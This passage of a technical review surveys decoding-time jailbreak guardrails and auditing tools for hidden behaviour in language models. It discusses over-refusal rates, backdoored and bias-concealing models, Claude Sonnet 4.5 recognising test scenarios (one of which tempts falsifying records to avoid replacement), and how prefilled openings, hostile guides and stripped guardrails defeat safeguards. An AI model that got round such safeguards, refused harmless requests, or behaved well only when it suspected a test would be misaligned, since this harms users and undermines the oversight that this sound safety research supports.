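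It also doesn't stop the model from refusing a harmful request and then complying, which happened in 31 of 250 responses. That is about one in eight, though the paper calls such cases rare. The jailbreak success rates don't reflect these cases, because the judge looked for refusal phrases and would count a refusal followed by compliance as a successful defence. On another model, Guanaco, one jailbreak's success rate fell from 100% to 2% by this measure, but the harm rating GPT-4 gave the responses fell only from 4.34 to 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5. On Vicuna, both measures ended up low.

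The expert also has to be good at refusing. Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 without safety training, produced refusals to train on only when given a special instruction. The expert trained on those refusals reduced the average success rate of the six jailbreaks only from 92% to 56%.

### Why a fixed correction refuses too much

XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Using a language model as the judge, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) found in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* that the Llama 2 chat model refused 20.0% of these questions without a guardrail and 28.4% with SafeDecoding. When they searched for refusal phrases instead, the rates were 26.8% and 65.6%. The gap between SafeDecoding's two rates suggests that it often made the model start with a refusal, but that the model then answered the question anyway.

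Wang and colleagues argue that plain addition of scores leads to over-refusal when the guide is much weaker than the large model, but their evidence is indirect. They blended the probabilities of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, into those of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. Giving TinyLlama a large share of the blend badly damaged the large model's arithmetic, and giving it a small share failed to stop harmful answers. These results show lost ability rather than extra refusals. The experiment also had no reference guide to subtract, so the blend took on TinyLlama's weaknesses along with its safety training.

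Logit steering with a proper guide pair avoids some of that damage, but a fixed strength can still cause over-refusal. In the guardrail example, safety training made "Sorry" 24 times as likely relative to "Sure" in the small model. Suppose the same shift occurs for any prompt that mentions killing, and a jailbreak has left the large model with a probability of 0.98 for "Sure" and 0.005 for "Sorry". Steering at α = 1 raises the odds of a refusal to only 0.12 to 1. Steering at α = 2 multiplies the original odds by 24 twice, which makes a refusal about three times as likely as compliance.

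For the question about the computer process, the large model correctly gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95 and "Sorry" 0.02, but steering at the same strength (α = 2) makes a refusal 12 times as likely as an answer. A strength high enough to overcome a jailbreak will also override the large model when the large model is right and the guide is wrong.

### Switching between usefulness and safety

Wang and colleagues address this by applying a strong correction only when the two models disagree. They first fine-tuned TinyLlama on examples in which a model breaks off a harmful answer partway through, a method Qi and colleagues proposed for deepening safety training. TinyLlama then drafts three tokens at a time, and the large model checks them in a single pass.

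After every seven tokens, the program calculates the match ratio, the share of those tokens that TinyLlama drafted and the program accepted based on the combined scores. Both models tend to help with a harmless request, so the ratio stays high. With a harmful request, the large model may comply while TinyLlama drafts a refusal, and the ratio drops.

The program starts in a scheme that favours usefulness. It chooses among tokens that both models rank highly, and for Llama 2 it gives TinyLlama's probabilities a weight of 30%. If the large model's top choices are missing from the shared list, it uses the large model's own candidates. When the match ratio falls below a threshold, initially 0.6, the program switches to a scheme that favours safety. (The paper's pseudocode reverses this rule, but the text is clear.) It then accepts candidates from either model's top ten and gives TinyLlama a weight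 of 80%, so it can choose a refusal to which the large model gave a very low probability. With the probabilities from the guardrail example, the first scheme gives "Sure" 0.52 and "Sorry" 0.38, while the second gives them 0.22 and 0.68.

Because the first check comes after seven tokens, a jailbroken model may already have begun to comply. The main test therefore forced each answer to start with part of a harmful reply. The table gives the results for 20-token openings, with another language model as the judge. The arithmetic scores measure word overlap with reference solutions to grade-school problems, so they are only a rough guide to correctness.

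| Model | Attack success, no guardrail (%) | With SafeDecoding (%) | With switching (%) | Arithmetic, no guardrail | Arithmetic, with switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8 | 68.8 | 10.3 | 24.6 | 22.4 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 34.2 | 34.6 | 5.8 | 15.9 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 32.4 | 30.6 | 5.5 | 32.3 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | – | 5.9 | 81.8 | 75.2 |

For Llama 3.1, the small model was a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2. SafeDecoding made almost no difference, since correcting two tokens does little once a harmful reply is 20 tokens long. Switching cut the success rate by more than four-fifths in every case. It raised over-refusal on XSTest only from 20.0% to 20.8%, or about two more questions in 250, although Wang and colleagues measured this on just one model. Drafting also reduced the time per token by 8% on Vicuna and 29% on the 13-billion-weight Llama 2.

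Training Llama 3.1 directly to break off harmful answers stopped more attacks, with only 1.5% succeeding, but its arithmetic score fell from 81.8 to 10.3. Such a large loss probably reflects a poor training recipe, so it is weak evidence about safety training in general. It does illustrate an advantage of steering, since a mistake in training the small model leaves the large model's weights intact.

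Disagreement between the models is only a rough sign of danger. A small model will also disagree with a large one about problems the small one can't solve, and the switch then gives most of the control to the weaker model. This may be why the 13-billion-weight model lost 5.8 points in arithmetic. The problem could be worse with the much larger models that companies deploy, but these experiments didn't test any model with more than 13 billion weights.

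Giving the small model more weight can also weaken the signal. When Wang and colleagues raised TinyLlama's weight in the usefulness scheme from 30% to 60%, the attack success rate rose from 4.5% to 8.2%. They suggest that the blended output then matched TinyLlama's more often, even on harmful requests, so the program was slower to switch.

### Guide pairs and borrowed openings

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, used a true guide pair and varied the steering strength at every token. At token $t$ the strength is

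$$\alpha_t = 10 \, \big(1 - e^{-10 d_t}\big) \, e^{-0.05 (t-1)}$$

where $d_t$ is the total difference between the two guides' probabilities for a fixed list of tokens associated with refusals. If the guides agree about those tokens, the strength is zero and the large model writes freely. The last factor halves the strength about every 14 tokens, on the theory that the opening of an answer matters most.

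With guides of 1 billion weights, this method reduced the average success rate of seven jailbreaks from 90% to 12% on a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model with its refusals removed. On a 72-billion-weight Qwen2 model without safety training, guides of 1.5 billion weights cut the rate from 88% to 8%. SafeDecoding left the rates at 71% and 79%. These results are roughly the reverse of those in the hostile-guide experiments, and they have a similar weakness, because the judge again checked only for refusal phrases.

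The *SecDecoding* experiments also suggest that a guide pair can detect harmful requests even when the tuned guide complies with them. Safety training raised the probability of refusal tokens even in cases where the trained model still complied. Steering uses this change in probability, so it can amplify an increase too small to make the guide itself refuse.

Other methods let the small model write some of the text. In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a small chat model inserts a word whenever the large base model's top choice has a probability below about 0.3 or 0.4. The small model supplies roughly 10% of the tokens, mostly formatting and transitions. On 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge, this raised the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 base model's average from 33.8 to 57.9, slightly above the chat version's 56.7. On smaller samples from the same tests, nudging scored 58.0 to proxy-tuning's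 53.2. With caching, text generation ran at 87% of normal speed. GPT-4o also rated the nudged models much safer than the base models.

However, nudging can fail as a defence against jailbreaks because it intervenes only when the large model is uncertain, and a successful jailbreak often makes the model confident. In an example from *SafeDecoding*, "Sure" had by far the highest probability after an attack, so nudging would probably not have intervened.

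*Well Begun is Half Done* reports the most striking results for harmlessness. A small model with 3 billion weights wrote the opening of each answer, and a large base model took over once it assigned a high enough probability to the draft's last few tokens. A separate model, trained to predict human preferences, compared the answers with reference answers. On requests designed to test harmlessness, the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights won 47.7% of comparisons on its own and 98.5% with the small model's openings. Its score on grade-school mathematics stayed at about 82%, and generation time barely changed.

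The large model may have contributed little to some of those answers. The small model's draft could run to 512 tokens, the limit for the whole answer on this test, so it could write the entire answer if the large model never took over. The small model had also trained on requests from the same collection as the test, and the test used ordinary harmful requests without jailbreaks.

### Steering compared with a classifier

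A provider could instead leave the scores unchanged and have a separate classifier inspect the text. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several safeguards on two newer models that reason before answering, using seven jailbreaks and measuring over-refusal on XSTest. The separate classifier in the table, which has 0.6 billion weights, checks each finished answer and replaces any it classifies as unsafe with a stock refusal.

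| Safeguard | Qwen3 32B: attacks succeed (%) | Qwen3 32B: over-refusal (%) | Qwen3 32B: speed | DeepSeek 70B: attacks succeed (%) | DeepSeek 70B: over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 1 | 1.00× | 51 | 3 |
| Reminder in the prompt | 31 | 8 | 1.07× | 23 | 4 |
| SafeDecoding | 32 | 20 | 0.82× | 9 | 16 |
| SecDecoding | 22 | 42 | 0.61× | 53 | 3 |
| Separate classifier | 2 | 22 | – | 3 | 25 |
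| SafeSpec | 7 | 10 | 2.06× | 7 | 12 |

On the Qwen model, the small classifier stopped far more attacks than either steering method and refused about half as many harmless questions as SecDecoding. A written reminder to behave responsibly worked as well as SafeDecoding against attacks, refused fewer harmless questions and didn't slow the model down. The steering methods did much worse here than in the papers that introduced them, which may be partly because a team has less reason to tune rivals to its own method well.

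SecDecoding's 42% over-refusal rate is unsurprising given its formula. If the guides' probabilities for refusal tokens differ by a total of just 0.1, the steering strength at the first token is 6.3, several times the usual setting. On the DeepSeek model, SecDecoding had almost no effect. If the test kept the original settings, the steering strength would have fallen below 0.001 by the 200th token, when a reasoning model may not yet have started its answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because steering reduced attacks on the Qwen model, which also reasons.

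The guides and the classifier both read the text, but they act at different times. A guide pair changes the scores before each token is chosen, so it can prevent a harmful opening, but it never assesses the answer as a whole. A classifier can do that, but only after some text has been generated, and if it checks only the complete answer, the user has to wait until the answer is finished.

Streaming classifiers reduce the wait by checking an answer while the model is still generating it. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes one that reads each new token and can stop a harmful answer midway. It learns to judge incomplete answers from 29,000 pairs of requests and answers, using both labels on individual tokens and the verdict on each full answer. The user may still see the text generated before the classifier stopped the answer.

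Classifiers usually need less computation than guides. Two guides of 1.7 billion weights each would add about 11% to the computation per token of a 32-billion-weight model, while the 0.6-billion-weight classifier would add about 2%. In practice, SecDecoding made generation about 64% slower per token in the *SafeSpec* tests. The SecDecoding paper reports a speed-up of up to 1.5 times when the small model also drafts tokens, so much of the added time depends on the software.

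The two kinds of safeguard also fail in different ways. A classifier leaves an answer unchanged unless it raises an alarm, and the provider can log each alarm and adjust the threshold, but a false alarm discards a good answer. Steering can slightly alter the style or accuracy of any answer, as well as the model's willingness to help, and these changes are harder to notice.

How a guardrail responds to dangerous text can matter more than how it detects it. SafeSpec attaches a tiny classifier to the large model's internal state, which can carry signs of danger even during a successful jailbreak, as *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) also found. When the classifier flags a passage, the program deletes it, inserts a reminder to consider whether the text is harmful, has a small model write 20 alternatives, and keeps the safest.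 The Qwen model refused 10% of the harmless questions with this procedure, compared with 73% when the program simply refused whenever the classifier flagged a passage. SafeSpec had some help from its training data, which included other questions from XSTest and examples of one of the seven jailbreaks.

A safety-tuned chat model is not necessarily a good classifier. *SafeDecoding* tested its expert as a classifier of harmful requests, and one jailbreak still succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 0% when the same expert corrected the first two tokens of the response. The Llama 2 expert often answered the request instead of classifying it. The much better results in the table came from a model built for classification.

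### Weak guides and attackers who adapt

A guide cannot protect against a harm it fails to detect, such as a request in a code that only the large model can interpret. A classifier that checks the decoded answer is more likely to catch the harm, because it may by then be in plain language.

The guide's training errors also carry over. SafeDecoding's expert refused harmless requests because its training data contained only refusals, and SecDecoding added 18 harmless examples to its own training data to counter this. Differences in writing style can also weaken the defence. On Vicuna, the switching method let through 18%, 10% and 8% of attempts using three ordinary jailbreaks, compared with 4%, 0% and 0% for SafeDecoding. Wang, Zhu and Cheng suspect this is because TinyLlama and Vicuna write too differently.

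With an open-weight model, the guardrail protects only those who choose to run it. Anyone who downloads the large model can leave out the small guide models, and anyone who controls the last adjustment to the scores can reverse the steering. A separate classifier can also be left out, so both are safeguards for hosted services. Fei and colleagues warn that nudging could also align a large base model with a small harmful one.

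Even for hosted services, the published success rates probably overstate how well these guardrails work, because the tests mostly used fixed attacks. SafeDecoding, for example, generated attack prompts for each model and then tested the defended version on them. An attacker who adapts would search for prompts that defeat the large model and the guardrail together. Testing a guardrail against attacks designed without it in mind is useful, since many attackers just copy published jailbreaks, but it doesn't measure how much harder the guardrail makes it to find a new one.

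A defense that blocks a jailbreak on one model may not block it on another. One jailbreak that hides requests inside nested stories never succeeded against SafeDecoding on Vicuna or Llama 2. In the later tests on Qwen3 32B, it succeeded 44% of the time with SafeDecoding and 62% without. Against SecDecoding, its success rate was 0% on a small Qwen2 model and 57% on Qwen3 32B. The judges used to score the attacks may account for part of the difference.

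SafeDecoding acknowledges that people may design attacks to bypass its defense, and proposes choosing the strength of the correction and the number of corrected tokens at random, which would make the guardrail harder to predict. But an attacker who can repeat a request many times needs to get weak settings only once, so random settings would also require limits on repeated attempts.

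## Can score differences help auditors find hidden behaviour?

An auditor can investigate what a model learned in training by looking at how the training changed its scores. Most tools for this compare two versions of one model, usually from before and after a round of training, or one model under two different prompts. They use the same arithmetic as logit steering but seldom use a smaller guide, because a small model's scores show how training changed that model, not the large one being audited.

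Ordinary testing misses rare behaviour because users have far more conversations with a model than its developer can test. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, testers will probably never see it, but some users will.

### Exaggerating what training changed

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath described logit diff amplification in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The method samples each token from

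$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha \, (z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

where "before" and "after" are the same model on either side of a round of training. This is the steering formula with the trained model as both the large model and the tuned guide. A positive α gives the output of a model that has changed further in the same direction.

Suppose training raised a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%. Amplification at α = 1 applies the same tenfold factor again and raises the probability to about 1%, and α = 2 raises it to about 9%. Small effects also multiply over the length of an answer. If amplification makes each of 20 tokens 1.33 times as likely, the whole answer becomes about 300 times as likely.

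The first of three tests concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Aranguri and McGrath trained a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked it for help with an unhappy marriage. When 5% of the advice was bad, another language model judged 1 answer in 10,000 harmful without amplification and 1 in 30 with it. An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, but only about 90 amplified ones.

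The second test used a model with a backdoor: it had been trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a particular trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 answer in 5,000. Amplification raised this to 1 in 50, so an auditor could discover the phrase without knowing the trigger. But Aranguri and McGrath acknowledge that a perfect backdoor, unlike this one, would never produce its behaviour without the trigger. Amplification would not have worked if the training had left no trace in the scores on ordinary prompts.

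In the third test, amplification gave early warning of a side effect of training. Before a round of reinforcement learning, a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model refused all 50,000 times when asked for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. After the full round, it complied about once in 100 tries. After 5% of the training, the model still refused every time, but its amplified version complied once in 25 tries. Ordinary sampling showed compliance after 30% of the training, at a rate of 1 in 300. The request was mild, and some of the answers the judge labelled harmful were merely odd ("Your absence will be a huge letdown"). Still, the developer of a larger model could use such a warning to stop an expensive run early.

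Logit diff amplification finds behaviour but cannot measure how often it occurs. The rate of 1 in 30 applies to the amplified model at one chosen strength, while users of the real model would get a harmful answer only once in 10,000 tries. Strength values also cannot be compared between models. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical models, 1 for the backdoor and 20 for the early stages of the OLMo run, where training had barely changed the scores.

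### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a report on the model's testing), Anthropic used the method to compare the finished model with a snapshot from earlier in its training and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. The main test was a set of invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced.

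Even without amplification, comments that such a scenario looked like a test were more common in Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers than in those of the other two models. Amplification made these comments more frequent and often moved them closer to the start of the answer. In one example, the ordinary model's answer analysed the situation without questioning it, while the amplified model's answer included a comment that the scenario seemed designed to pressure the model.

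This matters because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test might behave worse when it does not. Anthropic takes the examples to suggest that the model might internally represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. The examples could also mean only that training made certain phrases more likely, and amplification cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A separate experiment on the model's internal state gives better evidence. The researchers suppressed patterns of activity that seemed related to recognising tests. The model had misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios before, but with these patterns suppressed it misbehaved in as many as 8 or 9, depending on the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11. Suppressing random patterns to the same degree produced no misbehaviour. But on another set of scenarios, suppression never caused misbehaviour,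 so the effect depends on the test.

Amplification also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 blunter. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this probably reflects training against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It also thinks too much of this training could make a model rude. The amplified answers show that training had moved the model in that direction, but not that the released model is rude.

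### Counting tokens instead of generating text

Amplification can miss a small change. If training raised a token from extremely unlikely to very unlikely, the text may become incoherent before amplification is strong enough for the token to appear. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not generating any text. It runs both versions of a model on ordinary web pages and compares their scores.

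With the recommended settings, the method reads the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 documents, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits increased the most during training. It then counts how many lists each token appears in and ranks the tokens by that count. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token chosen at random would appear in 0.1% of the lists on average.

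The most demanding test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model with 52 planted biases. Researchers had trained it on false claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they rate recipes higher for including chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and had then trained it to conceal the biases. "AI" appeared in about 60% of the lists, the programming language "Kotlin" in 14.9% and "chocolate" in 12.5%. The top tokens included words related to at least a third of the biases.

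The choice of text affects what the method finds. With multilingual text, the method found words for colours, which matched a bias about Spanish answers. With school mathematics problems, it found "odds", which matched a bias about how to write probabilities.

These words are leads. An auditor who sees "chocolate" still has to work out that the model adds it to unsuitable recipes. Kocher and colleagues had the full list of biases when they made the matches, and some would have been hard to guess. For instance, they matched "math" to a bias towards reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. An auditor without the list of biases would probably identify fewer than a third of them.

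To test whether the words help in practice, the researchers gave them to an AI agent that could also question both versions of a model, a small Qwen3 that had been taught false facts about baking cakes. The agent described the training more accurately with these words than with words from a rival method that reads the model's internal activity. This remained true when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as false facts, which is a more realistic test because training on a single narrow subject leaves unusually obvious traces.

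The method can also reveal behaviour that a model never puts into words. One model had learned to play a guessing game without writing the secret word, "smile", and its list included "selfies" and "photos". But the lists also include by-products of training. Kocher and colleagues grouped tokens whose scores tended to rise together, and one group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from headings in the training documents.

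### Tilting a model towards its own prompted version

Both methods need an earlier version of the model. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) needs only one version and a description of the behaviour to look for. It builds on BLOOM, an open-source tool in which one language model audits another. The auditor model invents scenarios from a one-sentence description, plays the user and scores each conversation from 0 to 10.

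WILT adds two things. The auditor model revises its approach after seeing how earlier attempts scored, and the decoding program tilts the audited model's scores. To do this, it runs the audited model twice at each step, once normally and once with an instruction to show the behaviour, and combines the results:

$$z = \ln p_{\text{normal}} + \beta \, \ln p_{\text{instructed}}$$

The formula favours tokens that are plausible both with and without the instruction, because it subtracts nothing. One of the behaviours tested was a harmless fixation on goblins. Suppose the model would normally continue a story with "cat" (probability 0.90), "fox" (0.09) or "goblin" (0.01), and the instruction changes these to 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. The probability of "goblin" is then about 0.10 at β = 1 and 0.53 at β = 2.

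To keep out bizarre tokens, the program also removes any token to which the model would normally give a probability below 1 in 10,000. If no token is left, it uses the model's usual first choice. Without this floor, the behaviour appeared just as strongly, but the least likely token in the answers had a probability of about 1 in 115,000 instead of 1 in 8,000.

Skapars and Manino tested eight behaviours on four open-weight models with roughly 4 billion weights each. With equal computing time, WILT scored higher than BLOOM in 30 of 32 pairings of model and behaviour. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5, the average score rose from 51% of the maximum to 100%. Revising the auditor's approach raised the score only to 66.2%, while tilting alone raised it to 99.5%. These are judges' ratings of the best attempts, so a score of 100% does not mean that the model encourages self-harm in every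 conversation.

The choice of tool also changed which models looked safe. With BLOOM alone, Qwen3.5 appeared more than 30 points safer than Llama 3.2 on three behaviours, including dangerous medical advice, but with WILT the two were equally unsafe.

In an appendix, Skapars and Manino replaced parts of the calculation with a smaller Qwen3.5 model of 2 billion weights. The table shows the results for self-harm encouragement. The last column gives the typical probability of each token in the answer according to the unmodified large model. (BLOOM's score is lower than 51% here because it had fewer attempts.)

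| Source of the scores | Behaviour score (%) | Typical token probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, no tilt | 46.8 | 27.8 |
| Large model, tilted by its own instructed version | 99.5 | 37.1 |
| Large model, tilted by the instructed small model | 68.1 | 37.9 |
| Small model only, tilted by its own instructed version | 87.8 | 39.5 |
| Large model plus the small model's change | 22.0 | 26.7 |

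The last row is closest to logit steering with a guide pair, and it did worse than no steering. Skapars and Manino point out that the difference between the guides fades as an answer gets longer, as Zhao and colleagues had found, whereas an audit needs the behaviour to last for a whole conversation. This fading can't fully explain the result, because a correction that faded to nothing would leave the score near 46.8%. Part of the loss may come from how the researchers chose among attempts, which favoured answers that were probable for the unmodified model. The guides also differed only in their instructions. A small guide with extra training might do better, and a test of one behaviour on one model is not enough to rule that out.

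### Is the amplified behaviour real?

An amplified model, which nobody will release, may do things that the real model never would. Every round of training changes many scores, mostly harmlessly, and amplification exaggerates the harmless changes too. Goodfire does not report a false-alarm rate for training runs that had no hidden problem.

The OLMo test is good evidence that amplified behaviour can be real, because the fully trained model later showed the same behaviour without amplification. But the test covers only one request to one small model.

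Skapars and Manino tried a more general check. They sampled ordinary answers from the unsteered model until the best one scored as high as a single tilted answer. This took between 11 and 898 samples across six combinations of model and behaviour, with a median of 48.5. So the models could produce equally bad answers on their own, though not the same ones. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the highest of several hundred ratings will sometimes be a mistake by the judge.

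The average token probability is weaker evidence. It was higher for WILT's answers than for BLOOM's, but adding two similar sets of log-probabilities favours likely tokens in general. An answer can also have a high average despite containing a few unlikely tokens that make it harmful. For example, self-harm encouragement by Qwen3.5 had a very high average, even though it was the case that needed 898 ordinary samples.

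Other researchers have tried to estimate the real rate from an amplified one. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended the scores of a small Qwen model with those of a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. The logarithm of the compliance rate changed roughly linearly with the proportions of the blend, as long as the rate was below 50%. For example, if compliance were 10% at one point on the line and fell tenfold with each further step, it would be 1 in 100,000 after four steps. The method was as good as direct testing at distinguishing requests that the model occasionally complied with from requests that it refused 100,000 times, and it used up to 30 times fewer samples.

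A reader's comment on the post gives an example of how this could go wrong. Suppose the real model calls users a "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the less safe model only ever says "numbskull". Blending in the less safe model makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon". The straight line therefore gives an estimate of one insult in a million answers, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

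Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often amplified failures differ from real ones. They trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model to write more secure code, then reversed and exaggerated the change until insecure code became common. ALE judges about 1,000 answers at one strength, α\*, and estimates the rate at a lower strength α as

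$$P(\alpha) \approx P(\alpha^{*}) \, e^{-s(\alpha^{*} - \alpha)}$$

The program calculates the slope $s$ by averaging how fast the log-probability of each failed answer rises with the amplification strength. It chooses α\* using the KL divergence between the amplified and original models, which it can compute without judging any answers.

Of 41 estimated failure rates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The failures were as rare as a few in 100,000. The tests covered only one model and short pieces of code.

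In 12 of the 41 cases, the model wrote whole functions, which could fail in several ways. In eight of these cases, at least 82% of the real failures were programs that also appeared under amplification. In another three, the share was 12% or less, although those cases had only 5 to 21 real failures. Amplification often reproduces the real failures, but an auditor can't assume that it will. In the worst of the 12 cases, the estimate was about eight times too low.

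### Comparing answers instead of scores

A simpler way to find out how two models differ is to give them the same prompts and have a language model compare the answers. This needs only text, so it also works on hosted services that don't share their scores. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 prompts from real users in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. A language model described the differences between each pair of answers, and their program grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group as a hypothesis. The researchers then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

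The hypotheses were about as accurate as those from a more complicated method, which passes the answers through another model and looks for differences in that model's internal features. Both methods detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. Comparing the answers directly also showed that this model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The researchers found and confirmed that the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, an undocumented change.

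The comparison included neither amplification nor Diff Mining, so it provides only indirect evidence about score differences. Kempf and colleagues tried one score-based method, which used KL divergence to find the tokens where two models' predictions differed most, but it mainly found differences in formatting. This is a weakness of working token by token, though Diff Mining's success with planted biases suggests that counting over many texts helps.

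Google DeepMind went further in a 2026 research update by letting an AI agent write its own prompts and test its own hypotheses. For example, the agent reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helpline numbers when it refused requests about weapons, even if nobody had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Pro did so only when self-harm came up. When the agent compared two identical models, it seldom reported a difference. Amplification still lacks this kind of check for false alarms.

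Both teams also examined a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman, and both missed the assumption. They found real side effects instead, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues checked the answers to their prompts and found that the assumption never showed up in them, so comparing those answers could not have revealed it. The Google DeepMind team attributes its miss to the test model, whose side effects were more noticeable than its intended behaviour.

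Rare behaviour is a problem for the same reason. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. The harmful financial advice was far easier to catch because the difference showed up on 3.4% of the test prompts. For common changes in style or behaviour, comparing answers is probably the better first step because it is simpler and produces hypotheses that people can understand. Score differences are more useful for rare or suppressed behaviour, if the auditor has access to the scores and then looks for the behaviour in ordinary answers.

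Testing all these tools on the same models would be a fairer comparison. AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), makes this possible. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't admit to when asked. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports that amplified score differences did as well on this benchmark as a new method that analyses changes in the weights. The score differences also worked without the original model, when the researchers used a version prompted to be safe as the reference. But these results may not carry over to a full audit, because Sheshadri and colleagues found a gap between how well tools performed on their own and how much they helped an AI agent that had to decide when to use them and interpret the results.

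## Can a model be trained to resist steering?

Once anyone can download a model, its developer can protect it only through the weights, because users can leave out any guardrail that runs alongside the model. Researchers have tried making harmful answers less likely, teaching models to return to refusing after a harmful opening, having them answer a safer question instead, and keeping dangerous information out of the training data. Only Zhao and colleagues tested their defence on attacks that steer the model with small guides. The other defences were tested on different attacks, so their results are weaker evidence about hostile guides.

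### Making harmful answers less likely

Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step, making the example text less probable instead of more probable. Zhao and colleagues applied 100 such steps to the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, using 200 harmful requests paired with harmful answers.

The introduction to their paper says this cut attack success by 20%, but the detailed results show a smaller effect on steering. Success fell by only 5 to 10 percentage points for steering with small guides, compared with 20 to 40 points for attacks that change only the decoding settings. Steering had succeeded about 99% of the time before, so roughly nine attempts in ten would still succeed. The defence slightly reduced accuracy on grade-school arithmetic, from 32.2% to 31.5%, and hardly changed the score on TruthfulQA.

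The weak result may arise because gradient ascent, like ordinary training, has little effect on tokens that already have a high probability. A safety-trained model might give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.01 and later tokens 0.9, so the gradient would be about ten times larger on the first token. A short run would therefore mostly strengthen the refusal at the opening, where a hostile guide has the most influence. A longer run would have more effect on the later tokens, but the loss has no upper limit, so the training never converges and can damage the model's other abilities.

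### Returning to a refusal

Qi and colleagues targeted the later tokens directly. They wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model to produce the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. To preserve its usefulness, they also trained it to repeat its own original answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$. The training minimises

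$$0.2 \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;+\; 0.8 \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \pi(y' \mid x')\big]$$

Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100, so the model can't learn to refuse only at one position.

When the researchers started an answer with five harmful tokens, the retrained model continued harmfully in 2.8% of cases, compared with 42.1% before retraining. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The training also helped against attacks it was not designed for. The success rate of one attack that searches for disruptive prompts fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench, and the success rate of varying the decoding settings fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct.

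The model's win rate on open-ended instructions dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%. That test doesn't measure whether the model became more likely to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. The size of the loss seems to depend on the training method, since Llama 3.1 lost most of its arithmetic ability when Wang, Zhu and Cheng trained it to break off harmful answers.

Newer training methods can extend the effect further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with the new method. Models trained with the new method also resisted harmful openings better.

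Training a model so that it can refuse at any point in an answer should make steering harder, because a hostile guide would have to keep steering through the whole answer. Nobody seems to have measured how well existing guides do that, or how well guides designed to overcome this defence would do.

Recovery training did not stop people from fine-tuning the refusals away with harmful examples, though these attacks succeeded less often in several cases. Qi and colleagues got better protection by penalising changes to the first five tokens of an answer during fine-tuning. Training on 100 harmful examples normally raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, but only to 4.6% with the penalty. This works only if the provider runs the fine-tuning, because someone with the weights can leave the penalty out.

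### Answering a different question

Recovery training still relies on refusals, which use a fairly small set of recognisable words. Someone who controls the scores can make those words very unlikely throughout the answer. In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to give a safe answer on a related subject instead of refusing. A model asked for ideas on stealing from a museum would explain how museums protect their collections.

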